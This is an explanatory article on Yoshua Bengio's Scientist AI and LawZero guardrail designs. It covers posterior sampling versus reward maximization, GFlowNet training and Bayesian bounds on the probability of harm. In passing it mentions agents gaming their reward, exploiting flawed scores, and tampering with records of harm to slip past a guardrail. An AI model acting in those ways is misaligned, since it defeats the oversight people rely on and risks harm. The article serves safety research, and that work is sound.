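# Posterior Sampling Versus Reward Maximization in the Scientist AI Designs

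## What the Scientist AI is and what it samples

The Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit research organization in Montreal. The proposal is a response to leading companies' efforts to build agents, which are systems that plan and act by themselves. The companies train these systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in ways that earn it more of a numerical reward. Bengio fears that a capable enough system will find ways of getting reward that its makers never wanted. The Scientist AI would get no reward for the effects of its answers. It would approximate a Bayesian posterior, which distributes probability over all the explanations that fit the evidence.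 It would do this partly by sampling, which means drawing explanations at random in proportion to their probability instead of searching for the single best one.

### Prior, posterior and prediction

Suppose a laboratory has made a new compound and has to decide whether to heat a large batch of it. The staff have heated three small samples, and none caught fire. They have three theories: the compound never ignites, it ignites half the time whatever the quantity, or it always ignites in large batches and never in small ones.

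The *prior* is the probability each theory gets before anyone looks at the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the prior shrink exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so each extra bit halves it. If the half-the-time theory takes one bit more than the never-ignites theory, and the large-batch theory takes one bit more again, their priors are in the ratio 2 to 4 to 1. The *likelihood* is the probability a theory gives to the data the staff saw. Three small samples without a fire were certain under the never-ignites and large-batch theories, but had a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, under the half-the-time theory. Multiplying each theory's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives the *posterior*.

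| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Chance of fire in a large batch if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ignites | 0.571 | 1 | 0.762 | 0 |
| Ignites half the time | 0.286 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.5 |
| Ignites only in large batches | 0.143 | 1 | 0.190 | 1 |

The staff need one number for the batch in front of them. The *posterior predictive* averages the last column by posterior weight: 0.762 × 0 + 0.048 × 0.5 + 0.190 × 1, or about 0.21. Best-theory choice, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori or MAP choice, keeps only the theory with the highest posterior probability and so puts the risk at zero. More small tests would not correct that estimate. They would eventually rule out the half-the-time theory, but the other two predict the same result for every small sample, so the odds between them would stay at four to one.

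With three theories, the sum takes a minute. With every theory that a language can express, nobody can finish it, so it has to be estimated. Sampling here means drawing theories at random, each with its posterior probability, and averaging their predictions. In a hundred draws from the table, the large-batch theory would come up about 19 times, and the average would be near 21%.

### Agents, goals and mild optimization

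Bengio and colleagues define an agent as a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals, and they treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has a goal when it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data has no preference, though its designers would give it a preference of a sort if they counted one class double. A raw model of human text also has no goal under this definition, but a simple program can use it in a goal-directed way by putting a goal into the prompt at every turn and carrying out the replies.

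Optimization is the search through a set of options for one that scores well. The score is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a harder search is more likely to end at an option that scores high because the measure is wrong there. This effect is called Goodhart's law. *Mild optimization* means pursuing an objective only to a limited degree, without seeking out extreme solutions. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch included it as an open problem in their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer stops once the car is painted, while a hard one keeps spending resources to raise its score.

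A system that accepts the first plan it finds above some threshold may still choose an extreme one. Taylor's quantilizer, an early attempt to define mild optimization exactly, draws at random from the top fraction of options under a trusted base distribution. Bengio and colleagues point out that real agents maximize only approximately and are still agents. A system that optimizes mildly can therefore still be an agent with goals.

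### From blog posts to LawZero

Bengio proposed the idea in a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?*, where he argued for systems that build theories and answer questions while people decide what to do. In a second post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), he addressed the probability of harm. He argued that an AI that cannot tell which theory is right should look for plausible theories under which an action would cause harm, and that the action should not go ahead if that risk is too high.

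The February 2025 paper argued the case at length and deliberately used no equations. It proposed three uses for the Scientist AI: helping human scientists, acting as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do, and helping researchers build even more capable systems safely. Bengio founded LawZero that June. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero had US$30 million in funding at launch and more than US$35 million in total by the time of the Gates grant. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine piece, gives the launch figure as $40 million, which is presumably the same sum in Canadian dollars.

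In mid-2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplied the mathematics that the earlier paper had left out. It gives a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous system, given a list of assumptions. In July, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026). On September 16, it announced a commitment from Canada and Germany of up to C$300 million, more than seven times its initial funding (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that the money would pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership.

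The system itself is at an earlier stage, so claims about its safety are, for now, claims about a design. According to Be Giant in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that would estimate the harm in the actions of systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and block the risky ones. LawZero described NVIDIA's computers as essential for training and evaluating "core components" at scale. The 2026 paper gives requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the important step of turning raw text into records of who claimed what.

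### The designs of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* takes in observations and generates causal theories that would explain them, each with a posterior probability. An *inference machine* then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, which should approximate the posterior predictive. It keeps no memory between queries.

Both parts work on statements that are true or false, whereas an ordinary language model predicts words. A language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such things. The Scientist AI should treat the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and treat its truth as a hidden fact whose probability it must estimate. Working with statements also makes it possible to calculate the probability that a chain of arguments holds by multiplying the probabilities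 of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The probability of a string of words, by contrast, depends on how someone happened to phrase it.

Bengio and colleagues separate theories from answers because describing how something works usually takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. A world model that has found the rules can generate any amount of artificial data for training the inference machine, including examples of situations that are rare in the real record and dangerous when they occur. The long-term plan is to train from scratch in this way. For the short term, the 2025 paper makes a more modest proposal, which is to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses.

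The 2026 design keeps the earlier aim but uses different components. A *Predictor* estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true, either directly with a neural network or by averaging over explanatory statements that a second model, the *Explainer*, proposes for the query. Surrounding code, the *Scaffold*, controls whether the answer is released, and the *Guardrail*, which is the Predictor applied to questions about harm, can withhold it. The Explainer only needs to produce statements relevant to one question, so no component has to write out a whole theory of the world.

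### Four things a system can sample

"Sampling" can mean four different operations here, and a bad draw does not do the same damage in each.

The 2025 world model samples theories given data, drawing each theory with a frequency proportional to its prior times its likelihood. A generative flow network (GFlowNet), a neural network that learns to build objects step by step so that each appears in proportion to a reward, can do this by taking that product as its reward. An unlucky run of draws produces a poor estimate of some probability. The method is far from proven at the scale the plan requires. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers had tried it only on theories of narrow domains, short enough for networks much smaller than those of frontier AIs to write.

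The 2026 Explainer samples explanatory statements for a single query. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch. Asked whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the network might put the probability at 0.6 by intuition. Suppose the Explainer then proposes a proof sketch, and the Predictor puts the probability that it is sound at 0.9. If the sketch is sound, the conjecture is certainly true, and if it is not, say the odds are even. The probability of the conjecture rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. A useless sketch would have left the estimate about where it was. Misleading statements could distort the estimate, so the choice of statements matters, but the output is still a probability rather than an action.

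Sampling is less clearly safe when it is used to choose experiments. The 2025 paper argues that probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments without a reinforcement-learning agent. One method is to score each candidate experiment by its expected information, the average amount by which its result would reduce uncertainty about which theory is true, and to draw experiments in proportion to that score. In the laboratory example, another small test is worth about 0.11 bits, because it can only distinguish the half-the-time theory from the other two. Heating a large batch is worth about 0.70 bits. A sampler choosing between them would pick the large batch roughly six times in seven, even though heating it may burn the building down. Experiments are actions that can cause damage, and this score measures only information, so a person or another system has to check each experiment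 for harm before anyone runs it.

An agent would sample plans and actions in proportion to how well each would succeed. Neither design does this. However, the 2025 paper concedes that a user could get the same result by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. The same paper suggests that the inference machine might generate answers in proportion to their probability, and when the question is what an agent would do, those answers are plans. Preventing plan-sampling therefore depends partly on the mathematics and partly on controlling who may ask what.

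Mild optimization was first a question about plans, because carrying out an extreme plan can do harm. The highest-scoring plan may rank first because of a flaw in the score, and an agent that finds it will carry it out. The highest-scoring theory is only the most probable one, and the risk in searching hard for it and discarding the rest is overconfidence, as with the laboratory staff who put the risk of fire at zero. The two failures can occur together, since an overconfident guardrail may approve another system's extreme plan, but fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other. Asking whether posterior sampling is "mild" applies a term for choices to beliefs, and some of its meaning may not carry over.

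Bengio and colleagues liken the difference between ordinary training and the Bayesian approach to the difference between reward maximization, which can settle on any one policy that scores well locally, and reward matching, which tries to find all the ways in which the reward can be high. How much safety this difference provides depends on which of three views is right. The first is that sampling makes the design cautious because it keeps every plausible theory under consideration, including those that predict harm. The second, more sceptical view is that proportional sampling is still optimization, with a bonus for keeping choices spread out, and is only as mild as the bonus is large. The third is that the safety comes from the absence of goals, secured by a training process that never favours a model for the effects of its answers, and that sampling only helps make the probabilities accurate.

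## How a network learns to sample in proportion to reward

The three views differ on what proportional sampling does for safety, but all of them assume that a network can do it. If the list of options is short, no learning is needed, because a program can add up the rewards and draw each option with a probability equal to its share of the total. But nobody can list all possible molecules or all the theories that a language can express. A GFlowNet avoids the need for a list by building each object step by step, so training only has to get the probabilities of the individual steps right.

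### Flow through a graph of unfinished objects

Suppose a plant is dying and the possible explanations are drought, pests, or both, with rewards of 1, 3 and 6 respectively. The network starts with an empty explanation, adds one cause, and then either stops or adds the other. It can reach "drought" and "pests" by one route each, but "both" by two, because either cause can come first.

Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced GFlowNets in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, which treats such a set of routes as a network of flows. The flow is like water that enters at the blank page and runs along the routes. Each finished explanation drains off an amount equal to its reward, and at every point in between, inflow equals outflow. The total flow, Z, therefore equals the sum of all the rewards, which is 10 here.

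Two sets of probabilities describe the flow. The *forward policy* gives the probability of each next step from an unfinished object. The *backward policy* gives the probability of each previous step when tracing an object back to the blank page. The designer may fix the backward policy in advance, commonly by making all previous steps equally likely. With that choice, half of the 6 units that reach "both" in the example come through drought and half through pests. The drought branch carries those 3 units plus 1 of its own, for a total of 4, and the pests branch carries 3 plus 3, for a total of 6. The forward policy should therefore assign probability 0.4 to writing drought first and 0.6 to writing pests first. It should stop a quarter of the time after drought and half the time after pests.

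| Route | Forward probability | Z × forward probability | Reward × backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought, stop | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Pests, stop | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Drought, pests, stop | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 | 3 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Pests, drought, stop | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 3 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |

Drought alone comes up 10% of the time, pests alone 30%, and both, by its two routes together, 60%.

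The problem is hard because two routes lead to "both". A simpler method would weight each step by the total reward of everything it could lead to, as though every route ended at a different object. That method counts "both" twice and draws it 75% of the time. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that, in general, it draws each object in proportion to its reward times the number of routes to it. A graph with ten arrows, added in any order, has more than 3.6 million routes, so the number of routes soon affects the sampling much more than the rewards do.

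### The trajectory balance loss

The last two columns of the table agree in every row. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned this agreement into a training method. Write F for the product of the forward probabilities along a route, B for the product of the backward probabilities, and R for the reward of the object at the end. The trajectory balance condition is

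Z × F = R × B

and the loss on a route is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

loss = (log [Z × F / (R × B)])²

Suppose an untrained network starts with the correct Z by chance but makes every choice by coin toss. Each route then has a forward probability of 0.25. On the drought-only route, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 1, so the loss, with natural logarithms, is about 0.84. On each of the other routes, the sides are 2.5 and 3, and the loss is about 0.03. Training changes the network's parameters, including its estimate of Z, a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss. Here that mostly means stopping less often after drought.

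If the loss is zero on every route, the network samples objects in proportion to their reward. To prove this, we add up each side of the condition over all the routes that end at one object. The left side becomes Z times the total probability of producing that object. On the right, the backward probabilities sum to one because every way of tracing the object back ends at the blank page, so the right side equals the object's reward. The probability of the object is therefore its reward divided by Z. Since the probabilities of all the objects sum to one, Z must be the sum of all the rewards, even though that sum is never computed directly.

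The 2021 method used a different loss, *flow matching*, which compares inflow and outflow at each unfinished object. A third loss, *detailed balance*, compares the forward and backward flow along each step. Whitammer and colleagues found that with both of these losses, information about the reward is slow to reach the early choices on a long route, and that comparing whole routes sped up training. With all three losses, the training routes can come from any source that gives every route some chance of being chosen, so a designer can mix in random moves to make the network explore.

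### One option in a million

Suppose one option has a reward of 1,000 and a million others have a reward of 1 each. A maximizer that can find the best option picks it every time. A proportional sampler picks it with probability 1,000 ÷ 1,001,000, or about 0.1%. The sampler is a thousand times more likely to pick that option than any other single one, but the million others together account for nearly all of the total reward.

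The maximizer always chooses the option with a reward of 1,000, while the sampler hardly ever does. This helps the sampler avoid the option if its high reward comes from a flaw in the score, but makes it miss the best option if the reward is genuine. These odds assume that the rewards are used unchanged. Raising every reward to a power greater than 1 would make the sampler more likely to choose the option with the large reward.

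### Making a posterior the target

When the target is a posterior, the reward is prior times likelihood. For the laboratory's compound, with priors in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, the rewards are 4 for the never-ignites theory, 0.25 for the half-the-time theory and 1 for the large-batch theory. Dividing each reward by their sum, 5.25, gives the posterior. When there are too many theories to list, nobody can compute this sum, the *normalizing constant*. A GFlowNet needs only the reward of one theory at a time and learns the sum as Z. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 Scientist AI paper that only one distribution is proportional to prior times likelihood. Training therefore has a single correct answer, and more computing power can keep bringing the network closer to it without more real-world data.

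Calculating the rewards still takes computation. In *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets*, da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) point out that computing a likelihood requires going through the data, which may be impractical when the dataset is large and training needs the reward repeatedly. They propose dividing the work among several GFlowNets and combining the results.

A theory about one part of the world rarely determines how likely the observed data are, so Yoshua Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate that likelihood with the Scientist AI's inference machine. They predict that the machine will underrate theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. They see some benefit in this, since it is a reason to use chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. But it also means that a GFlowNet could reach zero loss and still sample from a distorted posterior.

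The older way to sample without a normalizing constant is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from some object and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that raises the reward. In the simple version that Fard (2025) describes, it accepts a change that lowers the reward with a probability equal to the new reward divided by the old one. If it runs long enough, it visits objects in proportion to their reward, but this can take impractically long when a wide region of low reward separates two peaks. From a peak with reward 1, it accepts a step down to reward 0.001 about once in a thousand tries, and it then has to cross the rest of the region without wandering back. A GFlowNet builds each sample from scratch, so it has no region to cross. It does the extra computation up front, during training, an approach known as *amortized inference*.

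### The founding experiments

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues first tested the method on a problem where they could check the answer, a four-dimensional grid with eight cells on a side (4,096 in all) and sixteen peaks of reward near the corners. They lowered the reward in the region between the peaks from 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.001. The GFlowNet matched the true proportions closely at every setting, while MCMC needed exponentially more samples to reach the same accuracy and took much longer to find each peak as this reward fell. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, found all the peaks more slowly than the GFlowNet, and only with an unusually large bonus for keeping its choices varied.

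The second test was to design small molecules that bind to a particular protein, in a space of up to 10¹⁶ states. The reward came from a network trained to predict binding on 300,000 molecules, of which only 233 scored above 8 out of 10. The best GFlowNet run found 2,339 molecules above that score, and only 39 of them were in the original data. If molecules with the same core structure count as one peak, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 high-scoring peaks, while an MCMC method called MARS found fewer than 100. The GFlowNet's best thousand molecules were also less alike than those of MARS or PPO.

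This is good evidence that GFlowNets find many different high-scoring objects, but weaker evidence that they sample them in proportion to reward, because the space was too large to check the proportions directly.

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, came closer to what the Scientist AI would need by sampling theories in the form of graphs, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. Researchers can read such a graph causally under further assumptions. The network starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, never closing a loop. The reward is the graph's prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. Every graph along the way is a complete theory, so they used a form of detailed balance that needs only the ratio of rewards before and after adding an arrow. That ratio takes little computation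 because a new arrow changes the score of just one variable.

With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to compute the exact posterior. The paper compared the GFlowNet with the exact posterior on twenty randomly generated networks with 100 data points each, and the two sets of probabilities for individual arrows and longer paths correlated strongly. With twenty variables, the GFlowNet was competitive with MCMC and other methods. With fifty, it was still competitive but its results varied more, which the paper attributed partly to the neural network not fitting the balance conditions well.

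They also tested the methods on real measurements of eleven signalling proteins in human immune cells. On 853 measurements without interventions, no method was much better than guessing at identifying which arrows belonged in the accepted graph. A larger set of 5,400 measurements, some from cells that biologists had perturbed, allows a more useful comparison because earlier researchers had computed exact arrow probabilities for it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the GFlowNet scored 0.700, better than the 0.665 of MCMC, the older sampler, but well below the 0.816 of the exact posterior it was meant to match.

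Deleu and colleagues also found that training is harder with larger datasets, because a single arrow can then change the reward enormously. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extended the approach to the numerical parameters that go with the arrows.

### Do trained networks match their targets?

Researchers have often judged a GFlowNet by how many high-reward objects it finds when the space is too large to enumerate. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) showed that this can be misleading. They trained two popular variants without forcing the flow into each finished object to equal its reward, an omission they suspect also affected some of the original experiments on those variants. Both variants found far more high-reward objects than ordinary trajectory balance but sampled in the wrong proportions.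 A commonly used accuracy measure, which compares average rewards, gave them 100% on every task, while the network that had learned the right distribution scored between 81% and 97%.

As a replacement, da Silva and colleagues proposed a test that takes small groups of objects and compares the network's relative probabilities within each group with the relative rewards. On two tasks where they could also compute the true error, the test's rank correlations with that error were 0.99 and 0.90, and the test was up to a thousand times faster.

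Longer training does not remove every cause of wrong proportions. Many GFlowNets use graph neural networks, which cannot tell certain graphs apart. In one construction, the network could not distinguish two possible additions to a graph, so it chose each equally often throughout training, even though they led to objects with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. Giving the network the resulting graphs as input before it chose solved the problem. Errors near the start of construction can also do more damage than errors near the finished object, because more of the flow passes through the early steps.

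*Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that reducing the trajectory balance loss brings the sampler closer to its target. In *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on the sampling error that grows with the square root of the average loss, multiplied by a factor for coverage. That factor becomes very large if training seldom visits the places where the forward and backward flows disagree, so a low loss is reassuring only if training visits those places often enough.

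If the special option in the one-in-a-million example had a reward of one million instead of 1,000, it would need to get half of all draws for sampling to match reward. A network that treats every option alike would still draw it only about once in a million tries. The network's average loss would be only about 0.0002, because its flows balance perfectly everywhere else, yet half of the distribution would be missing. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming a limit on the imbalance everywhere, but nobody can check that assumption throughout a large space.

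The same failure in the laboratory would make the sampler underestimate the risk of fire. If it had never visited the large-batch theory, it could still have zero loss on the other two, with Z settled at 4.25. It would then put the risk at about 3% instead of 21%.

Several 2026 papers address this problem of missed regions. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example in which a network keeps drawing from a region it already fits well and misrepresents other regions of high probability. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026), Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita identify a way training can make the problem worse. The standard update treats the choice of training routes as fixed. If the update also accounts for how it changes that choice, the network can reduce its measured error by avoiding the regions where its errors are high. Dall'Antonia and colleagues used this analysis to design a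 method that explores more efficiently on standard benchmarks. *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) notes, however, that better exploration often takes a lot of computation, because many strategies run the network repeatedly for each sample.

LawZero's short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing model to propose explanations. The closest case so far is language models, which researchers have already fine-tuned with GFlowNet losses. According to *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026), the resulting models still tend to collapse onto a few openings and favour certain lengths. The paper attributes this to weak feedback to the early words and a biased choice of which past examples to reuse in training. A model with this fault could propose many wordings of one theory and few rival theories.

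Hu and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include good coverage, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The bound can't fall below a floor set by what the network is able to represent. *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows* (Brunswic, 2026) proves that the speed of training near the solution depends on how quickly a random walk along the backward policy spreads out. In Brunswic's words, GFlowNets "do not escape the cost of mixing during training". Slow mixing, which makes MCMC slow to sample, therefore slows a GFlowNet's training instead, and the trained network can then draw samples with little compute.

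Brunswic also proved that some flow-matching losses can be close to zero while the sampler is badly wrong, if routes can loop back on themselves. Loops are possible in language models that revise words they have already written, but not when each step only adds a piece.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error in the 2025 paper. They compare training to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter, where each position is a theory and its altitude is the theory's probability. Failed *exploration* means missing a whole mountain. A network can guess where other mountains might be from the terrain it has already covered, but it would have to visit every spot to be certain. Failed *exploitation* means finding a mountain but getting its shape or summit slightly wrong.

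They consider the second error easier to handle. Existing techniques can put a confidence interval around a network's estimate, and a guardrail can apply a stricter limit when the interval is wide. For missing mountains, they suggest giving the system every theory scientists have already proposed, so that it at least checks those. This would probably be enough in the laboratory, since a chemist could easily think of a compound that ignites only in large batches, but it would not help with a danger nobody has thought of yet.

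## The view that sampling makes the design cautious

A network that samples theories in proportion to their probability has to keep the less likely ones, including any under which an action would do harm. Bengio and his co-authors consider this a safety advantage. In the 2025 paper, they argue that ordinary training tends to make networks overconfident. Many explanations often fit the data equally well, and the usual training objectives give a network the same score whether it spreads its belief over all of them or puts it all in one. If two explanations are equally good and only one predicts harm, a network that believes only the other will rate the action as safe.

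More data does not always remove the ambiguity, because several causal theories can fit even unlimited observations, as Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Suppose two faults in a power plant always occur together. The theory that the first fault causes the second fits the records as well as the reverse theory does. An engineer who hopes to prevent both faults by repairing one component needs to know which theory is true, but cannot find out from more records of the same kind.

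### Reward matching and ambiguous instructions

Reward matching means sampling in proportion to reward. Suppose two policies, or rules for choosing actions, earn rewards of 10 and 9. A maximizer may settle on either, because a search that finds the worse policy first can get stuck there if every small change lowers the reward. A matcher has to use the better policy 53% of the time and the other 47%, so it cannot meet its training objective until it has found both. If the matcher samples theories instead of policies, and the reward is prior times likelihood, reward matching is posterior sampling.

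A program can learn to match rewards without searching for the best policy. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) shows that it can evaluate a policy that picks every step uniformly at random, with suitably rescaled rewards, and use the results to build a sampler that matches rewards as a GFlowNet does.

Matching would be an odd way to choose between two policies, since the system would carry out the worse one nearly half the time. It makes more sense for theories, because a system can keep several and consult them all before anyone acts.

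Bengio and colleagues expect this to help most when instructions are ambiguous. If a system commits to one reading of a safety rule, that reading may have a loophole. Keeping every plausible reading lets the system estimate the risk under each and reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them, so nobody has to write an exact definition of harm. In his 2024 post, Bengio also advises against training on human-labelled examples of harm, because a network could easily learn the examples instead of the concept. He would have people describe the harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process, and let the system work out the plausible meanings from human culture as a whole.

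The 2025 paper gives another reason to keep several theories. A planner that searches simulations from a single overconfident model may find what the paper calls "false treasures", plans that succeed in simulation only because the model is wrong. A plan that relies on one theory's mistake will often do badly under the others, so a system that checks the plan against all of them is more likely to catch the mistake.

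### Best theory, sample, average and worst case

Suppose a guardrail has to apply the rule "do not disturb nesting birds" to a robot that proposes to mow a meadow. Theory A, with a posterior weight of 0.51, is that the rule covers only nests in trees, so mowing is harmless. Theory B, with a weight of 0.49, is that it also covers nests on the ground, and the mower has a 50% chance of hitting one. The guardrail could estimate the harm from these two theories in four ways.

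| Method | Estimated chance of harm | With a limit of 10% | With a limit of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-theory choice | 0 | Allows mowing | Allows mowing |
| One posterior sample | 0 or 0.5 | Allows it 51% of the time | Allows it 51% of the time |
| Average over theories | 0.245 | Blocks mowing | Allows mowing |
| Worst plausible theory | 0.5 | Blocks mowing | Blocks mowing |

The single sample is hardly more cautious than a coin toss. If the robot proposed the same plan five times and the guardrail drew a new theory each time, the plan would have a 97% chance of getting through at least once. The cautious methods are the average and the worst case, and neither requires randomness. Sampling is a way to estimate the average when there are too many theories to add up. In this example, a hundred draws would give an estimate of 0.245, with a typical error of about 0.025.

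Bengio and colleagues use both cautious methods and do not always separate them. When they discuss ambiguous instructions in the 2025 paper, they recommend using the expected probability of harm, which is the average. When they describe the guardrail, they recommend using the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation. For the meadow this probability is 0.5, because mowing never breaks the narrow reading and breaks the broad one half the time. With more readings, it could be higher than the probability of breaking the worst single reading, since an action might break different readings in different circumstances. The 2024 post sets a stricter rule for severe harm, under which the AI should not take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause, for example, human deaths.

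The choice between the average and the worst case matters most when an unlikely theory predicts severe harm. If a theory with a weight of 0.01 predicts certain disaster, it adds 0.01 to the average risk, while a worst-case rule that counts the theory as plausible puts the risk at 1. A guardrail that uses the average could then allow the action under a 10% limit, so it needs a much lower limit for catastrophes than for minor damage.

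A worst-case rule has its own weakness, because its result can depend on how finely someone divides the theories. The 2024 post proposes looking for a single hypothesis whose posterior weight times its predicted harm exceeds a threshold. For theory B, this product is 0.245. If theory B consisted of 49 slightly different versions with a weight of 0.01 each, the product for each would be only 0.005, and a threshold of 0.01 would miss them all, even though the average would still be 0.245.

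### Theories that a small sample misses

A hundred draws will miss a theory with a weight of 0.01 about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 460 draws, or about 4.6 million for a theory with a weight of one in a million. Missing a rare theory hardly changes the average risk across the draws, but it can lower the worst-case risk from 100% to zero.

Bengio's answer in the 2024 post is to sample theories on the assumption that the action has caused harm. Suppose the main theory has a weight of 0.99 and gives a 0.1% chance of harm, while a rare theory has a weight of 0.01 and predicts harm for certain. Given that harm occurs, the rare theory's probability rises to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91%, so it turns up in about nine out of ten draws instead of one in a hundred. Bengio compares this to a person about to do something risky who suddenly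 thinks of how it could go wrong and hesitates.

This only works if the network has learned the rare theory. Treating a false theory as plausible only makes a network more cautious than it needs to be. Bengio considers a missing theory, like the undiscovered mountains in the 2025 paper, the serious danger, because the network almost never draws it, so its samples do not reveal the gap. A network with such a gap can be confidently wrong about harm, though Bengio expects this less often than with a network that keeps only one theory.

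The 2024 post, like the 2025 paper, proposes giving the network every theory people have written down. If the network discards only the theories that the data contradict, its estimate should reflect any harm that a person could foresee using a plausible published theory.

### The Bayesian oracle guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out what a guardrail could guarantee if it had the correct posterior. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the guardrail averages the members' estimates of harm, the correct member may be outvoted. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the result is never lower than the correct member's estimate. Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail also has to take posterior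 weight into account.

Their first bound applies when the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. The guardrail looks for the *cautious theory*, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. The paper proves that after some finite number of observations, the true probability of harm is never higher than the cautious theory's estimate. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory eventually has the largest posterior weight. From then on,

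posterior(true) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(true) × harm(true)

The left-hand inequality holds because no theory has more weight than the true one, and the right-hand inequality holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing both ends by the true theory's weight gives the bound. The proof does not establish how many observations are enough.

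It also requires every theory to predict a different distribution of observations. The laboratory's compound does not meet this condition if the staff test only small samples, because the never-ignites and large-batch theories predict the same results. The search still gives a sensible answer in that case. The products are 0 for the never-ignites theory, 0.024 for the half-the-time theory and 0.190 for the large-batch theory, so the guardrail picks the large-batch theory and puts the risk of fire at 1.

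The second set of bounds drops the requirements that observations be independent and that theories make different predictions. It relies on a limit on how misleading the evidence is likely to be. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is one divided by that posterior weight. If the true theory is generating the data, the price does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most one in ten.

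This directly gives a weak bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the cautious theory's product divided by both δ and the true theory's prior. In the laboratory, if the large-batch theory is true and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.190 ÷ (0.1 × 0.143), or about 13, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

To get a stronger bound, the guardrail keeps each theory whose posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every more probable theory. It then takes the highest estimate of harm among these theories. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every point in time, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

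For the compound, the large-batch theory has a fifth of the combined weight of the large-batch and never-ignites theories. An α of 0.25 therefore excludes it, and the estimated risk is 0. An α of 0.1 includes it, and the estimate is 1. If the large-batch theory is true, a 90% guarantee requires an α below 0.0143, which keeps all three theories.

Keeping a set of theories also helps when an agent might tamper with the records of harm. "Harm" may mean harm that happens under one theory and harm that somebody records under another. The two theories make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so observations made during that time cannot favour either. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both. A guardrail that assumes the worst case could then block the first attempt to tamper, because tampering is harmful under one of the theories.

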